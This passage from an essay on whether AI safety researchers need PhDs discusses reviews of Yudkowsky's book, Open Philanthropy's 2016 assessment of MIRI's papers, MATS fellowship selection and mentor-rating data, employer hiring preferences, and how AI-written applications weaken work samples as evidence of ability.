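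Many more people had to make that decision in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called for an immediate halt to developing superhuman AI. The publisher introduced the two as "pioneering researchers" and printed admiring endorsements, which serve much the same purpose as recommendation letters. The New Statesman (2025) reviewer mocked Yudkowsky's account of himself as "an extremely clever boy" who burned out at 11 and could not continue in mainstream education.

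Other reviewers concentrated on Yudkowsky's claims. In The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the critic recalled his failed prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent "and still be right." The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set the author aside because all that mattered was whether the book was correct. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, called Yudkowsky an influential co-founder of MIRI and then examined the argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors never fully explain, faults a thesis examiner would also look for.

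So a famous author can be taken seriously without a degree. But Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for some 25 years by then, and an unknown self-taught researcher with the same argument would have had trouble finding a publisher, let alone reviewers. Book reviews are also weak evidence of how officials or other scientists weigh his lack of credentials.

### The costs Gleave accepts

Gleave thinks most criticisms of PhDs are correct but the alternatives are usually worse. He calls the mental health of graduate students "notoriously bad" and says many get little support. The former student in Germany, who left unhappy and unproductive, blames lonely work, long waits for positive feedback and a peer review system that seems random. Gleave enjoyed his own PhD and suspects that much of the strain comes from learning to lead research, whether in a PhD or elsewhere. He thinks independent researchers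 may fare just as badly, while people in more structured jobs often do better.

Pay is also low. Gleave says a PhD stipend feels like an improvement to someone who has just finished an undergraduate degree, but like a massive cut to someone from industry. He advises people who plan to work for a company first to keep to a strict budget so they can still afford to return to academia.

The most serious drawback for alignment is that PhD students learn to predict whether an idea will work but, by default, learn very little about whether it would make AI safer. A supervisor with no interest in safety could give a student 130 accurate judgments about whether ideas will work without ever discussing their effect on safety. Gleave suggests that students write one- or two-page summaries of their best ideas, then ask safety researchers whether the work would help and other AI researchers whether it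 is feasible. He also recommends safety conferences, shared offices and internships. Some people outside universities can use all of these too. A PhD therefore gives students little advantage in learning which problems matter, unless their department has its own alignment researchers.

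## What reviews of MIRI's papers, fellowship data and hiring surveys show

Gleave's view that untrained researchers skip basic precautions is his own impression, and much of the case against degrees relies on a few people's careers. Two sets of records provide somewhat better evidence. In 2016, a funder asked professors and AI researchers to review some of MIRI's work, which was done outside a university. More recently, MATS compared its fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings, which gives some evidence on whether degrees predict who does well.

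### What experts thought of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, found MIRI's research hard to assess because much of it fell outside any established academic subfield. Before deciding on a grant in 2016, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, favoring those by newer staff so that it could judge what further hires might contribute. All five came from Agent Foundations, and four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

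The funder had four technical advisors for the review: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who has no degree. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on "logical induction," and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

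The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." The notable exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The advisors compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison is unflattering because the four papers had seven authors between them, although these people also had other work.

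Most of the advisors also didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safe, and they thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000. It made the grant partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early and partly because it was unsure of its own assessment.

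MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, good and bad papers would have received similar reviews, and we can learn little from the reviews about the quality of the work. But Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did impress its reviewer under these conditions. Outsiders could apparently recognize strong work by MIRI, at least when it belonged to an established field. This paper's field was interactive theorem proving, in which a person builds a proof with software that checks each step.

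MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were generally "reasonable" and accepted that its explanations might be weak. It disagreed about two papers that the reviewers had considered unimportant, because those papers had led directly to logical induction, which MIRI considered a more significant result.

A year later, MIRI's confidence in that result looked more justified. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now had a better case that the work might be extremely valuable. One review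 is weak evidence of quality, but the episode shows how much an unusual research group can depend on finding a reviewer who sees value in its work.

None of this tests whether researchers need degrees. Most authors whose education MIRI lists had studied at university. Scott Garrabrant, who has a PhD in mathematics, was the first author of both papers the reviewers thought unimportant and the main author of the result that won the larger grant. Fallenstein, who has a bachelor's degree, co-wrote the paper that reviewers liked best and one that they didn't. No university group went through the same process, so there is nothing to compare MIRI with. The reviewers were also judging MIRI's choice of problems along with its skill. The reviews are more relevant to supervision, which the advisors singled out as important, but the supervised student they considered was hypothetical.

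MIRI may also have trained people better than those five results suggest. In an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd named Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger as people without PhDs who spent years at MIRI and then helped to start new lines of research. Shlegeris works on AI control, which means getting useful work from AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Hubinger studies how a trained system might acquire goals of its own. Kidd treats them as exceptions, since he thinks most people who start new research directions in AI safety spent a long time in science PhDs. He says that Shlegeris and Hubinger also learned among experienced researchers.

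### Whether degrees predict who does well at MATS

MATS places about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort, and around 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program. MATS (2026), an analysis of the program's selection process from May 2026, covers five cohorts. It is unsigned, and its summaries don't always agree with its tables, so the tables are the better guide.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the clearest finding, that applicants' scores on a coding test predicted admission fairly well but had almost no relationship with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the program. It measures how well the test predicted admission using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one.

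A second analysis, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, combines education with the coding score, counts of the skills on each resume and, in the two later cohorts, human reviewers' scores for each application.

| Cohort | Coding test's AUC for admission | Coding test's correlation with mentor ratings | Variation in ratings that all features explain | What chance alone would give |
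|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 14% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% | 17% |

The summary gives the explained variation as below 25% in every cohort, but the table lists 34% and 26% for the last two. Even the table's figures are too high, because a model with several features will always fit a small group partly by luck, and each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. The last column estimates this effect, assuming five features in cohort 7 and nine in the others. After the standard correction for it, the features explain about 0%, 23% and 12% of the variation.

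Education is only one of those features, and its share of the variation can't be determined from the totals. But no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, so the data don't support the idea that degrees reliably identify the best fellows. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record explained 16% and 18% of the variation in two cohorts, while counts of the skills on a resume explained 5% and 6%, about what chance would give.

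These results are also biased by range restriction. Mentors rate only the applicants who got in, which usually makes anything MATS used to choose them look less useful than it is. An applicant who gets in with a poor coding score usually has another strength, such as a good research record. Among fellows, weaker coders will therefore tend to have better research records, and the two differences partly cancel out in mentors' ratings.

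The effect can be large. Suppose the coding score and the rest of the application are unrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. If MATS added the two together and admitted the top 5.5% of applicants, the coding score's correlation with performance among the fellows would be only about 0.09. In a cohort of 70, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.24 in either direction, so MATS might well find no correlation. In practice, MATS gives the coding test less weight than this, which makes the distortion smaller. Three results near or below zero still suggest that the test is a poor guide, but they don't prove that it would be useless for choosing among all 2,200 applicants.

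Comparing fellows by degree has the same problem. Someone without a degree who is chosen over 95% of applicants has probably already done something impressive. If they do as well as a fellow with a PhD, MATS has chosen well, but a typical applicant without a degree might still do much worse than a typical applicant with a PhD.

The ratings are also a rough measure of ability. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but MATS found that fellows who score high on one tend to score high on the others. It suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a person influences every score. Mentors also have only three months to judge each fellow.

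### Fellows without degrees

Few MATS fellows have a PhD. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15% have one, about 20% have no bachelor's degree, and the median age is 27. In the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that 10% had a PhD, 17% had a master's as their highest degree and 48% were still studying for a degree. These figures are good evidence that people can get into the field's largest training program without a PhD.

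It is much weaker evidence that they can do so without going to university. Kidd described the 20% as undergraduates, though he added that some may never have applied for a bachelor's program. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, about 2% of the 4,812 applicants to cohorts 6 through 9, or roughly 100 people, had not been to college. MATS says it selects 4–7% of applicants, so if these people were accepted at the same rate as everyone else, about four to seven of them became fellows, which is too few to show whether they did better or worse than graduates.

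Kidd does think experience matters. He said that fellows with previous research experience do "so much better on average" than those with less, and he advised many people to stay in academia through a PhD. A PhD is one way to get that experience, but his observation doesn't show whether it prepares fellows better than a research job or several years of serious independent work.

### What employers want to know

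MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the people they needed. Most of the technical organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they were extremely selective. They preferred people who could work with little supervision, and they couldn't risk hiring the wrong ones. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they knew, more than any other evidence, including credentials, interviews and even publications.

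They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant." This weakens one of Gleave's arguments for the PhD, that professors are well placed to write strong recommendation letters. A letter may help much more if the professor already works with people in AI safety.

The interviews are a summary of impressions, with fewer from governance than from technical work. MATS also has an interest in the result, since it provides the extended observation and trusted references that employers said they wanted. But its selection data are consistent with the interviews. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors' teams shortlisted 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. They shortlisted 11.3% of applicants with a referee from academic AI or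 machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those without one. Part of these gaps may reflect relevant work that applicants with such referees had already done.

It is less clear that these references identify better researchers. In the one cohort with data on both, MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows with a referee from a safety organization had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic AI averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the others. The groups are small, and range restriction applies here too. Once the model included the reviewers' scores, knowing that a fellow had a referee from a safety organization did not improve its predictions.

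A MATS fellowship has become a credential. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their resume, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents could choose several answers, and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so these counts don't measure the program's effect. They do suggest that fellows value being easier to recognize as good researchers about as much as improving their skills.

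Kidd says that "credibility" is part of what MATS provides. Fellows leave with a senior researcher's reference, proof that they passed a demanding selection process, and usually some published work. By his count, 80% of the program's 446 alumni have gone on to permanent work in AI safety, some as independent researchers on grants. People without degrees can get a credential that employers respect, but they first have to win one of very few places.

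Employers told MATS that they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. They expected that within two to five years, AI would leave them needing fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. Research taste is hard to show on a resume, and some employers said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

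### When AI can write the application

Self-taught applicants have relied on public work and work tests to show what they can do. AI has made both less convincing. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that because of generative AI, a polished paper is no longer evidence of months of effort. He proposes that reviewers read only a 1,500-word brief to judge whether the project is worthwhile, and that AI models check the experimental record in an appendix.

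MATS has already met this problem in its own selection. For the summer 2026 program, 393 applicants took a test of research taste in which they assessed an imaginary research project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that graders labeled 24 of them "Cheated" for misusing AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so scores alone would not have revealed the cheating. Mentors' teams shortlisted only three of the 24, so the label seems to have worked for the people MATS caught, but nobody knows how many it missed.

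AI-written text was much more common in the rest of the application. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants. The flagged applicants did slightly worse, but detectors make mistakes, and some of these applicants may have used AI only to correct their English.

When work samples become weaker evidence of ability, applicants without credentials are hurt most. Suppose an employer expects 40% of applicants with a relevant degree to be good enough, but only 10% of those without one. If good applicants are nine times as likely as weak ones to submit an excellent work sample, an excellent sample raises the chance that an applicant without a degree is good enough from 10% to 50%. If AI helps so many weak applicants that good ones are only twice as likely to submit an excellent sample, the chance rises only to 18%.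 For an applicant with a degree, the same sample would then raise the chance from 40% to 57%.

Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy reached a similar conclusion in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?*, a theoretical paper that 冷眸 (2026) summarized for the Chinese site Huxiu. In their model, AI makes applications less informative, so employers rely more on previous experience. Applicants who would be good at the job but have no experience lose the most. Adding a cheap assessment before the expensive final one can give some of them a chance again.

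Universities are looking for similar checks. Lance Fortnow raised the problem in "How Will We Judge?", a November 2026 post on *Computational Complexity*, his blog with Gasarch. A group of theoretical computer science faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, also favors judging people on three papers, as many European committees already do.

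An AI safety employer could question self-taught applicants in the same way. It could also let them use AI and judge what they do with it. Neel Nanda's applicants spend about ten hours on a small research project. Kidd says they may use any AI tools they like, as long as they find something interesting. Some employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.
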